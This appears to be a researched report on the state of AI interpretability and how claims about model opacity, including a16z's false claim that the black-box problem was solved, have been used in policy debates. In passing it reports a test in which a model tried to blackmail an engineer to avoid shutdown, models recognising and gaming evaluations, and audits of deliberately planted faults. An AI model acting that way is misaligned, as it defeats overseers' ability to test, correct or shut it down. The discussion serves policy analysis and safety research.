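Researchers were no more confident than the official assessors. Two months before the interim report, *Safety Cases* (2024) examined the kinds of argument developers could use to show that an AI system is safe enough. It rated interpretability arguments as potentially strong but weak to moderate in practicality, because current methods gave evaluators only a "hazy understanding" of a model's cognition. Such an argument has to show that no dangerous reasoning occurs anywhere in the model, and a tool with too little resolution could miss that reasoning.

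That year, Anthropic researchers extracted features from a medium-sized language model, including ones for unsafe code, deception and power-seeking, and changed the model's behaviour by turning features up or down. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of companies' published work, notes that the researchers claimed only to have shown that the approach could plausibly be useful. The result soon made the interim report's emphasis on very small networks look dated. In July, *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024), which was not an official assessment, still stated that mechanistic interpretability worked only for toy models.

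In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues wrote that interpretability research still had "considerable distance to cover" towards most of its goals. Those goals included monitoring models for dangerous behaviour, editing their mechanisms and predicting how they will act in new situations. Several of the contributors worked at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the caution came partly from the companies with the best access to frontier models.

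By May 2026 the complaint had become more specific. Orgad and colleagues argued that the field mainly lacked criteria for judging whether its findings lead to practical decisions, and needed new methods less urgently. They cited an analysis of citations to interpretability papers, which found that other researchers mostly borrowed ideas from the papers and seldom credited them with changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates a model. At a 2025 workshop on making interpretability actionable, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. The share is probably higher across the field, because researchers who submitted to such a workshop were trying to be practical.

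The table sets the official verdicts beside the research of the time.

| Official text | Verdict | Compared with research at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Techniques for explaining outputs "severely limited" | Matched; the remarks on very small networks dated quickly |
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | Research still nascent | Matched the caution of Sharkey and colleagues |
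| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Methods "uniquely" allow assessment of internals | Somewhat generous; true almost by definition, with practical advantage unproven |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Outputs "cannot yet be reliably explained" | Matched |
| AI Forge list, June 2026 | Methods "do not currently scale" | Too sweeping for probes, fair for detailed explanations |
| Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | Unique practical value "unclear" | Matched the evidence that Barez and colleagues later collected |

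### What recent results add

The strongest results from 2025 and 2026 come from using interpretability to change models. PISCES, a method Barez and colleagues describe, removes a network's knowledge of a topic, such as biological toxins. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features linked to the topic, locates the stored values in the network that activate those features most, and rewrites those values with the features reversed. The model's accuracy on the topic falls to roughly chance, while its general abilities survive. The 2024 interim report warned that such edits typically cause unintended side effects. This was true of early methods, but Barez and colleagues report that newer ones have largely reduced the problem.

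Other successes have little to do with safety. Orgad and colleagues cite a robotics study that used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example helped or harmed a model. The researchers discarded the harmful demonstrations and matched or beat the best existing results with 33% of the original data. Another team extracted new chess concepts from a network and taught them to human players. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that such cases make up a small fraction of the literature.

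Results are weaker for steering a model or finding out what it is hiding. Researchers can steer a model by adding a direction to its activations, for example to make a medical chatbot keep giving sound advice when a patient argues with it. Prompting often works better, and a direction derived from one set of examples often loses its effect on related tasks.

A comparison of auditing agents, AI systems that investigate another model by choosing their own tests, is more directly relevant to government. Barez and colleagues report that giving these agents current mechanistic tools, including activation oracles (models that describe another model's activations in words), brought no clear gain over studying behaviour alone. This is close to the comparison that the 2026 Singapore document calls for. The result covers only the tools available at the time, and better tools might change it.

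PISCES is a limited success by Sharkey and colleagues' test for understanding, because it gives researchers some control over what a model can do. None of these results comes close to letting researchers predict a network's behaviour on arbitrary inputs, the ability that matters most to a government deciding whether it can trust a model in untested conditions.

### What a clean result is worth

Interpretability can also mislead the people who rely on it. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception, though one might be in the other 70%.

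A rough calculation shows how little the team has learned. Suppose that it had put the chance of such a circuit at 10%, and that the circuit was equally likely to be anywhere in the network. Even a perfect tool would miss it 70% of the time. The team should therefore lower its estimate only to

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 0.07.

A drop from 10% to 7% is worth having, but it would not justify a public statement that the model isn't deceptive. In practice the team would be worse off, because its tool would be imperfect and it would have no agreed way to measure what share of the computations it had examined. The same applies to a team that inspects the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour and finds nothing wrong. An assessor who reports that a company "used interpretability" in a safety evaluation should therefore also report how much of the model the company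 examined.

### How these reports are written

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and the British government provides much of its secretariat and holds the copyright. The independent writers have full discretion over the content, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text. Members of the Expert Advisory Panel, whom governments and international bodies nominate, give only technical feedback. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

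For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts. The panel, senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society then reviewed a consolidated draft. The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which develop interpretability methods and have an interest in how outsiders rate those methods. They may have corrected mistakes, but the edition's assessment of interpretability remained unfavorable.

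The writers summarise existing research and make no specific policy recommendations, so they never advise a government to fund interpretability or to require it. They rely on work that has already been published, and the full editions appeared 13 months apart, which is a long time in this field. Words such as "debated" mean that experts disagree, but the writers don't estimate how likely either side is to be right. An official who quotes "severely limited" in a speech leaves out both the disagreement and the successes described in the chapters.

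The United States had a nominee from its Department of Commerce on the 2024 panel, but it isn't among the 29 countries listed with nominees in the 2026 edition. Its absence probably has little to do with interpretability, since the White House's 2025 Action Plan described the inner workings of frontier models as poorly understood.

The Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Huawei and ByteDance. It aims to identify problems that deserve research, which encourages contributors to emphasize what remains unsolved. They did not all agree on how to rank the priorities, so the title slightly overstates their agreement.

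Several people worked on more than one of these texts. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, sat on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus and was a senior adviser on Barez and colleagues' survey. Stephen Casper, a researcher who has criticised the field for weak evaluation, was in the writing group for the 2024 and 2026 safety reports, was a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore Consensus and co-wrote Sharkey and colleagues' review. Fazl Barez contributed to the Singapore Consensus and co-wrote Orgad and colleagues' paper.

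Agreement among these texts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be, although the overlap is natural in a small field, and people who know the work well are the right people to assess it. DARPA's list came from a different process, the workshop with AI companies and government agencies, and its writers also judged the methods immature. This makes immaturity the best supported of the official criticisms.

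## Who told lawmakers that the black-box problem was solved, and was it?

In late 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) told President Biden and a House of Lords committee that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. One of its partners told US senators much the same. The claim was false. At the time, researchers could explain a few narrow behaviours of large language models and had begun to sort the activations of very small models into meaningful features, but nobody could work out why a leading model gave a particular answer. The partner and a signatory of the letter to Biden later admitted that the claim was wrong. Critics who followed the case know of no correction to either government.

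### One sentence for three audiences

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and a16z responded with an open letter. *The Stifling Potential of Biden’s Executive Order on AI* (2024), a University of Minnesota law journal article, dates the letter to 3 November and describes the signatories as prominent academics, venture capital executives and heads of AI startups. They worried that the order would stifle open-source AI and welcomed talks on rules that left room for it.

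The signatories acknowledged that advocates of safety guidelines often bring up the black-box nature of AI models, but wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. They did not name the advancements. The full sentence appears in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book that argues against building superhuman AI.

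Besides the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the signatories included Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. The Press Herald also names Amjad Masad of Replit, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Tobi Lütke of Shopify. Meta and Mistral both publish open-weight models, so some signatories had a direct commercial interest in how the government treated such models. LeCun and Mensch were also experienced machine-learning researchers with the expertise to judge a claim about black boxes.

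The same sentence is in a16z's written evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models. The committee's call for evidence ran from July to September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. If Anyone Builds It describes the evidence as later than the letter to Biden, which would mean a16z sent it after the call closed. The evidence was public by 29 February 2024, when the blog Astral Codex Ten attacked it in a post that Scene Wiki's *A16Z* reproduces.

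The senators heard the claim on 6 December 2023 at the eighth AI Insight Forum, one of a series of closed-door meetings that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held with outside experts. Participants sent written statements of up to five pages beforehand. Casado (2023), a general partner at a16z, put the claim even more firmly than the letter had, writing in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* that recent advances by the AI industry "have now solved this problem".

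These documents are not independent. In *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, the firm warned the Lords that Britain could fall behind in "cybersecurity, intelligence operations, and modern warfare". Casado gave senators the same warning about the United States in the same words. The evidence to the Lords also has a numbered point on academic research that closely matches his. The firm seems to have adapted one text for several audiences, so the claim's three appearances show how widely the firm distributed it but don't make it better supported.

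### Why the argument needed the claim

Casado made the claim in his safety argument, the first of three numbered arguments against restricting open-source AI. He wrote that when a company publishes its code, thousands or even millions of people search each line for flaws, whereas a flaw in a closed system may stay hidden for a long time. He compared this public scrutiny to peer review.

The comparison works well for ordinary software. If a programmer hides an instruction that sends customers' data to a stranger after a certain date, a reviewer who reads the published code can find the line and see what it does. But if a language model has learned to do the same thing, a reviewer who has every published parameter still won't find a line that means "send the data", because the parameters aren't labeled. Defenders of open models who rely on peer review therefore have to explain how anyone would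 review the parameters. Casado answered that the industry had solved the black-box problem.

Without that answer, he could still have made a weaker argument. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient*, a January 2024 paper on AI audits, finds that auditors who can see a model's parameters and activations, rather than only query it, can mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and train it further to see what it is capable of. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has most of that access. Publishing a model's weights therefore helps outsiders look for dangerous behaviour, but they have to do so by experiment and may miss it.

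Casado's other arguments didn't depend on his claim about black boxes. He wrote that heavy regulation would let a few large companies dictate the future of AI, that academics needed open models because they could not afford to train their own, and that the United States risked losing its lead over China.

### What researchers had shown by November 2023

The most promising new result came a month before a16z wrote to Biden. In October 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They separated its activations into more than 4,000 features, many of which had a clear meaning, such as DNA sequences, legal language or Hebrew text. This was real progress on the old problem of neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

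But the model was a toy, far smaller than the leading models of 2023. Anthropic announced that the main remaining obstacle was engineering rather than science. That was optimistic, and the engineering still had to be done. According to Barez and colleagues, that took until 2024 for models with billions of parameters.

A list of features also doesn't answer the question that a16z claimed to have settled. The signatories wrote of "the logic behind their conclusions", meaning the reasoning that leads a model to an output. *If Anyone Builds It* distinguishes what an AI is thinking from why it is thinking that, and describes the second question as harder. An auditor who knew that a feature for legal language was active while a model answered a question about a contract would know something about what the model was thinking, but not why it had decided that the contract was invalid.

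Researchers had studied larger models by other methods, with partial success. In May 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in its 2019 model GPT-2 XL, and scored each description by how well it predicted when the neuron would be active. Just over 1,000 descriptions, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 was perfect. That July a team at Google DeepMind examined how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice test. The researchers found the attention heads most responsible for this one small skill, but their explanation held only partly when they replaced the usual answer labels with random letters.

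Later results do not make the 2023 claim look any better. If Anyone Builds It describes a demonstration from the end of 2024 by Transluce, an independent research lab. Transluce's researchers asked Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters, whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and it answered incorrectly. They had already recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each position in the network, and had trained another model to summarise the results in English. Some of the positions most active as the model answered were linked to the September 11 attacks, to dates or to Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly.

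Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI who co-wrote the book, writes that he started applauding because he had never before seen anyone find a mistaken influence inside a language model and remove it. But he points out that a programmer could easily have fixed the same mistake in a five-line program. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could have explained every number in their program. Yudkowsky estimates that interpretability has achieved less than a thousandth of that understanding, though he admits that he didn't calculate the figure.

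The demonstration also supports part of a16z's case. Transluce could do the work because Meta had published the model's parameters. Open models let independent researchers study opacity, which is a good reason to protect these models, but the researchers are studying it because it remains a problem.

### Could the sentence have meant something true?

The statement from a16z referred to the logic behind a model's conclusions and to recent advances, so the firm probably didn't mean only that anyone can look inside an open-weight model. Companies had been publishing models' parameters for years. The firm may have been thinking of explanation tools such as SHAP, or of the reasons chatbots write out when asked. Both existed in 2023, but both can misdescribe how a model reached its output.

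The remaining possibility is that somebody at a16z read about Anthropic's October result and took it for a solution, though this is still a guess. People in the field have since argued about whether researchers invite such mistakes with confident headlines. Some think researchers should write more defensively, knowing that lobbyists may quote them. Others reply that Anthropic's researchers had always listed what remained to be done, so the blame lies with whoever overstated their work. The second view seems fairer in this case, since anyone who read past the announcement would have learned that the model had one layer.

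### The rebuttals

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave the most direct rebuttal. *Lies and deception*, a 2024 article by the journalist Garrison Lovely and a colleague, quotes him as calling the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". Nanda also said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the claim was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Google sells closed models, which could bias him against open ones, but his argument doesn't depend on that, and the interim International AI Safety Report took much the same view six months after the letter.

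Leo Gao, who works on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, also said in 2024 that it was accurate to say "we don't understand how neural networks work". Company leaders later made similar statements, and *If Anyone Builds It* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI in 2024, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in 2025. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* quotes Amodei as saying that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Anthropic funds interpretability research and benefits when people think it is urgent, but a chief executive has little reason to tell customers that nobody understands his product unless that is true.

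Some critics overstated their case. Astral Codex Ten said that no AI researcher would support the claim, but LeCun, one of the best known, had signed a letter that contained it. He may have agreed with the letter as a whole without thinking about that sentence. The blog also suggested that a16z either didn't understand the field it invests in or was committing perjury. Parliamentary committees rarely take evidence on oath, so perjury is the wrong word, although a witness who deliberately misleads a committee can be in contempt of Parliament.

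Lovely calls the claim a lie, but the evidence that a16z lied is weaker than the evidence that the claim was false. Nothing public establishes that a16z knew it was false when it wrote to Biden. Nanda argues that a firm with a16z's expertise had no excuse for not knowing, which amounts to accusing it of serious carelessness.

### Two concessions and no known correction

Carmack, the famous programmer who signed the letter, said he "hadn't proofread" it. He called the statement "clearly incorrect," adding, "but I don't care much about that issue." A signature on an open letter may therefore mean little, though officials who saw his name would reasonably have assumed that he had checked the technical claims.

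Casado's concession matters more, because he had made the claim to the Senate under his own name. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that he acknowledged, when pressed, that the statement wasn't true, and Lovely writes that he retracted it. Both accounts come from opponents of the firm and neither quotes him, but they agree on the substance. Lovely adds that Casado still had the claim pinned to the top of his Twitter page several months later, and that he and a16z did not respond to a request for comment.

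An admission on social media doesn't reach the people who received the original claim. According to If Anyone Builds It, on a page from 2025 or later, neither a16z nor any signatory is known to have contacted the American or British government to correct the record. A firm could have done so privately, for example by writing to a committee clerk. But the copy of Casado's statement on Schumer's Senate website still contains the original sentence with no note of correction, so a Senate aide who found it there would have no reason to doubt it.

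### What lawmakers did with it

The Lords committee published its report on 2 February 2024. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the report's main criticism was that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. The committee wanted more attention to economic opportunities and to near-term security and social risks, and it called the danger of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves, "real and growing". Its chair, Baroness Stowell, said soon afterwards that the government must not take sides between open and closed technology, according to Computing's *'Open source must be part of AI future', Lords committee*.

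All of this would have pleased a16z, but that doesn't show that its claim about black boxes had any effect. The committee could have worried about regulatory capture, or refused to favour closed models, while believing that nobody understands how open or closed models work. It had also heard better arguments for openness from others. The inquiry gathered views from 41 experts, according to Holyrood's *The puzzle of generative AI policymaking*. Public witnesses included representatives of Hugging Face and Stability AI, both of which distribute open models. Moez Draief, the managing director of Mozilla.ai, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that open source creates transparency because many people can examine and test a system. His argument, unlike a16z's, requires only that people can observe what a model does.

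Other evidence weighed against the claim. At the first public hearing, a professor of machine learning, evidently Neil Lawrence of Cambridge, described his field as a tradition of seeing how things play out in practice. According to the UK Parliament transcript, he warned that people expect a digital computer to be right every time, while a system that learns from data will make mistakes that come from that data. He was not answering a16z, but his account implies that developers find out what such a system does by running it, which would be unnecessary if they could read its logic. Ian Hogarth, whose Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Security Institute, also testified at that hearing. The institute's research agenda still treats reading a model's internals as an unsolved problem.

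The timing also limits how much influence the evidence can have had. If a16z sent it after the letter to Biden, as *If Anyone Builds It* implies, the committee had less than three months to consider it before publishing its report. Casado had already made his concession by 21 November 2024, when Stowell opened the Lords debate on the report (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). The debate would have been a natural moment for a16z to correct its evidence.

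In Washington, senators heard the opposite case at the same meeting. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, argued that people should expect to lose control of very capable general AI systems. Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, took a position between the two. He said competition in the open-source community "could be a powerful tool" for improving safety and security controls, on conditions that included a more modular approach by the leading developers. He accepted part of Casado's conclusion, but his reason was competition, not that anyone could read a model's reasoning.

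### Later versions of the argument

Casado's statement is the best documented case of anyone telling members of Congress that the problem was solved. Witnesses may have repeated the claim, with less publicity, at the many AI hearings that Congress and the state legislatures have held since then.

In the following year, a16z's largest state campaign was against SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. On 2 August 2024 Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that it would hinder innovation and weaken American leadership in AI. Lovely's article lists claims by a16z that its writers consider false. It treats two as dominant: that developers would have to prove their models could never cause harm, and that a shutdown rule would kill open-source AI. It cites the black-box claim only as an earlier example, from the letter to Biden. The writers would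 probably have mentioned a repeat of that claim in California if they had found one, but its absence from the article is only weak evidence that a16z did not repeat it there.

By 2026 some defenders of open models were relying on a different argument. That July, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, published a letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Fortune (2026) counts about 25 signers, among them Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and a16z itself. They wrote, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that open weights allow a broad community of researchers and developers to "examine their behavior", find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. People can examine a model's behaviour without understanding its internals, so this argument, unlike Casado's, doesn't depend on solving the black-box problem. It also gives less assurance, since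 outside testers may never find a rare trigger.

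## How is the state of interpretability used to argue for and against regulation?

Most people who raise opacity in debates about regulation agree that nobody can reliably explain what an advanced model does, although a16z claimed that the problem had been solved. They draw very different conclusions from this. Some want to ban the most powerful systems, while others want more testing, lighter rules or more money for research. Their disagreement must therefore come from something else, often an unstated premise.

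### Legal limits on systems nobody understands

The argument for limits runs as follows:

1. Nobody, including the developers, understands how the most advanced AI systems work.
2. People can't be confident of controlling a powerful system they don't understand.
3. Companies are trying to build systems more capable than any person.
4. Therefore the law should stop or limit this work until people know how to control the results.

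Members of the House of Lords made parts of this case in a debate on 8 January 2026 (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Foster said that developers grow modern AI systems instead of building them piece by piece, so no one, "not even the initial AI developers", understands them. Lord Goldsmith quoted Anthropic's chief executive as saying that "maybe we … understand 3%" of how AI systems work. Lord Goldsmith supported prohibiting superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until someone knows how to control it.

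That chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published numbers in April 2025 that give the same percentage. He wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Thirty million is 3% of a billion. But this counts only the concepts researchers have found, and they can find a concept without knowing how the model uses it.

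The weaker premise is that control requires understanding. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown what the drugs do. Amodei lists economies and the development of the human brain among the things people understand in principle, and sometimes control, without knowing the details. These examples are a good reply for most AI systems but are less convincing for superintelligence, because a capable model, unlike a drug, might behave differently when it is being tested.

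Opacity also makes it harder to show that the danger is real. Amodei wrote in 2025 that nobody had caught a model thinking deceitful thoughts in a real-world setting, because nobody could look. He said this left theoretical arguments, which some people find compelling and others "laughably unconvincing". In the later Lords debate, Goldsmith cited an experiment in which an Anthropic model tried to blackmail an engineer about to shut it down, and Lord Clement-Jones cited a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which the attackers used AI agents. Neither settles whether a model would develop hostile aims unnoticed, because the first happened in a test and the second was people misusing a model.

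The minister, Lord Leong, replied that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, where data protection and equality law already cover decisions about jobs and credit. Clement-Jones asked whether this gave the developers of general AI a free pass. Leong said the government was still deciding at what level to regulate. His approach gives refused loan applicants some protection, because the bank has to answer for its decision. It does much less about a model that escapes its developer's control, which could happen before any customer used it.

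### How far the 2026 calls for a ban depended on opacity

Of the twelve peers who spoke before Leong, only Foster and Goldsmith relied on the claim that developers don't understand their own systems. Lord Fairfax, who had secured the debate, asked for a British ban on developing superintelligence and a matching international agreement. His reasons were the race between companies, systems that could improve themselves, and warnings of human extinction. The campaign group ControlAI had helped him prepare his speech.

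Goldsmith made control the condition for lifting a ban, and control is different from interpretability. Researchers might map a model's internals and still be unable to change its goals, or they might find a reliable way to contain a model they couldn't interpret.

Baroness Harding argued for limits on AI that don't depend on its opacity, so no discovery about the inside of a neural network would undermine them. She recalled the Warnock inquiry of 1982 to 1984, which led to the rule that scientists may not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days. At the time they could keep embryos alive for only a couple of days, so the law set the limit before the science reached it, and the limit has lasted 40 years. Harding wanted philosophers and social scientists to help decide in the same way what AI should be allowed to do.

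The government also cited the poor understanding of AI systems as a reason to be cautious about legislating. Leong said that until scientists agreed on how these systems work, ministers might do too little about real threats or restrict innovation too much. He pointed to the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 frontier models, and to its Alignment Project.

Later that month Amodei published a 38-page essay warning of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would cause civilisation-scale damage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he wanted smart, speedy intervention. The lines Axios led with are about whether society is ready for such power and don't mention opacity.

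### Testing the results instead

The most developed official case for testing is the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), which the committee published on 28 May 2024 after hearing from 33 witnesses. The committee called the black box perhaps the most far-reaching of its twelve challenges for AI governance. It observed that most public policy, like the scientific method, depends on people being able to see why someone reached a decision and to check the steps. Its reasoning was:

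1. The basis for a neural network's output may be unknowable.
2. The network's predictions may be very good all the same.
3. People can check outputs without seeing the reasoning.
4. Therefore regulators should give priority to testing and verifying outputs.

The committee went further than its evidence when it concluded that the workings of some models "are and will remain unexplainable". The interim International AI Safety Report, which it cited, said that researchers "currently cannot" produce understandable accounts of how general-purpose models reach their outputs. The committee didn't need its prediction, because a regulator who has to act now should test outputs even if explanations might be available in ten years. It also quoted the Lords report on large language models, which called the models "very complex and poorly understood", so the Lords committee had evidently not accepted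 a16z's claim.

In the press notice *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons committee, said that biases may not be detectable in the construction of a model, so there should be more emphasis on whether its outputs have unacceptable consequences. The committee wanted independent testing before deployment, and it wanted companies to publish figures on bias in their models' outputs, much as they report pay gaps.

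Testing can be very informative without any knowledge of a model's internals. Suppose a regulator tests a lending model on 3,000 applications, chosen at random from the kind the bank really receives, and finds no unacceptable decisions. If the true rate of such decisions were p, the chance of finding none would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

This chance falls below 5% when p is more than about 0.1%, so the regulator can be fairly confident that fewer than one decision in a thousand is unacceptable.

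The calculation fails if the model behaves differently during the test. Bengio and other assessors reported in 2026 that models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them. Amodei compares questioning a model about deception to asking a man whether he is a terrorist, which can reveal something but is obviously unreliable. A lending model is unlikely to behave differently during a test, but this possibility is the best reply to the committee's argument when a frontier model might conceal a dangerous ability. In that case, more test cases don't help much.

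Regulators also need access to the models. The committee was concerned by reports that developers had not let the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) test models before release. The committee asked the next government to name any company that refused access.

A model's good average performance does little for an applicant it refuses. The committee said that trained people should always review such decisions and that those affected should be able to challenge them. But it had also warned that a human in the loop "may be unequal to the power and complexity" of a model. A reviewer could still correct a wrong income figure, or decide the application again, without knowing why the model refused it. The committee also told regulators to try to establish how a model reached its outputs, while accepting that they could not be certain.

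The government published its response in January 2025. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, *Governance of AI*, ministers promised to consult on binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most powerful systems. A year later, in the Lords debate, Lord Colgrain complained that the legislation had still not appeared.

### Senator Schumer's demand for explanations

In the United States, Chuck Schumer wanted companies to provide the explanations that the Commons committee thought might be impossible. He announced his SAFE Innovation Framework on 21 June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (CSIS, 2023). SAFE stood for security, accountability, foundations and explainability.

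Senate Democrats' prepared text, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, shows that Schumer took explainability to mean explanations for users. He said a person who gets an unexpected answer should be able to ask "why did AI choose this answer, over some other answer" and receive a simple reply. He called explainability perhaps the most important issue of all, and acknowledged that even experts don't always know why algorithms produce the answers they do. Without it, he said, Congress might not achieve its other goals.

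Schumer didn't want companies to reveal their algorithms, because that would expose valuable intellectual property and help adversaries. He also thought the average user had no need to know the inner workings. But he wanted to "require companies to develop a system" that would tell users why they got an answer and where it came from. A chatbot can often show where an answer came from by citing a web page, but explaining why it chose that answer is much harder. Schumer left the solution to the companies and experts.

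Eleven months later, four senators, including Schumer, published the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a roadmap for Senate committees. They had held nine forums with more than 150 experts. Schumer had planned a forum on "Transparency, explainability & alignment", but the senators instead held one that combined transparency and explainability with intellectual property and copyright.

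The roadmap's chapter with the same title as that forum has nine recommendations, on matters such as training data, the labelling of AI-generated content and the use of people's voices and likenesses. None mentions explainability. The word appears elsewhere, in a list of research subjects that deserve funding and in a passage on high-risk uses. In that passage, the senators accept that Congress might need case-by-case requirements, and they ask committees to explore "if and when an explainability requirement may be necessary".

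Schumer's requirement had therefore become a question for later. The senators didn't say that explanations had proved impossible, and they were cautious about most other rules too. *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found minimal calls for explicit guardrails in the roadmap. Schumer's reason for acting had been AI's opacity, but he explained the delay by saying that regulation is very hard "because AI is changing too quickly", as quoted in Engadget's *Chuck Schumer is dropping the ball on regulating AI*.

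### When a duty to explain becomes a ban

Opponents of a general duty like Schumer's can argue:

1. Nobody can reliably explain the outputs of the most capable models.
2. If the law required a reliable explanation, companies could not lawfully offer these models.
3. Many people benefit from them.
4. Therefore the law should not require explanations.

R Street, a free-market think tank, made a milder version of this argument in *The Schumer AI Framework and the Future of Emerging Tech Policymaking*. It warned that rules requiring AI to be perfectly transparent or explainable before launch would cause bureaucratic delay and make compliance costly. It wanted policy to focus on outcomes rather than system design, which is close to the Commons committee's position.

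R Street also quoted Schumer as though explainability were so difficult because of the threat to intellectual property. In the speech, he made these points separately. He called the problem technically complicated, and later gave the threat to intellectual property as a reason to keep algorithms secret, an objection his proposal had already addressed.

Some evidence suggests that a duty to explain decisions can keep a model out of a market. Amodei gives mortgage assessments as a case where the law requires explainable decisions and opacity is "literally a legal blocker" to adoption. But banks still assess mortgages with other models, and a rule that bans one kind of tool may do borrowers little harm if another works about as well.

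Michael Capps, co-founder of the explainable-AI company Howso, replied in a written statement that Schumer's office published that transparent alternatives exist "right now, today" and that governments should encourage people to use them. He had a commercial reason to say so, but Rudin's work on short lists of rules supports him where the data form a table of meaningful columns. No readable model can replace a general-purpose chatbot, however. The argument against mandates is therefore weak for lending but strong for the systems that prompted Schumer's speech.

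In another respect, a mandate might be too easy to satisfy. Schumer asked for simple explanations, and any language model can write one in seconds, whether or not it is true. Unless the law also required explanations to be faithful, companies could comply without making their models any less opaque. But researchers can't yet reliably check faithfulness for large networks, so a mandate covering them would probably produce either unreliable explanations or something close to the ban that its opponents fear.

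### Time for the science to catch up

Amodei accepts the alarming part of the case for legal limits. He calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful AI works. He nevertheless opposes making interpretability compulsory yet. His reasoning is:

1. Companies could have AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as soon as 2026 or 2027.
2. Researchers will probably have a reliable scan for problems in advanced models, an "MRI for AI", within five to ten years.
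3. The scan is so undeveloped that nobody knows what a law should require companies to do.
4. Disclosure rules and export controls would make it more likely that the scan arrives in time.
5. Therefore governments should regulate lightly for now and use export controls to buy time.

He based his optimism on recent results. Anthropic's researchers had begun to trace circuits in models, such as one that goes from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In another experiment, one team planted a fault in a model and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. However, they knew there was a fault to find, which a developer examining a real model would not know.

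The disclosure rule would require companies to publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Amodei expects this to let companies learn from each other and to show the public which are behaving more responsibly. Anthropic had already published a safety policy, so the rule would be less of a burden for it than for some rivals. Amodei also says that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. These facts don't make the proposal wrong, but they are reasons to ask whether disclosure would be enough. A company could truthfully report that a scan found no problems after examining only a small part of the model.

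He argues that export controls on advanced chips would slow China and give the United States a lead of one or two years. Democracies could then use part of that lead to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. If China and the United States reached those systems at the same time, competition would make any slowdown essentially impossible.

Amodei's dates are hard to reconcile. In April 2025 he estimated that the scan would be possible within five to ten years, which puts it at 2030 to 2035. If powerful AI would otherwise arrive in 2027 and developers spent a full two-year lead waiting, it would arrive in 2029, still a year before the earliest end of that range. He can reply that "within" allows for the scan to come sooner, and that partial progress helps. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In July 2026 the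 Singapore Consensus still described it as unclear whether mechanistic interpretability offered any unique practical value, so the company had little time left to meet that goal.

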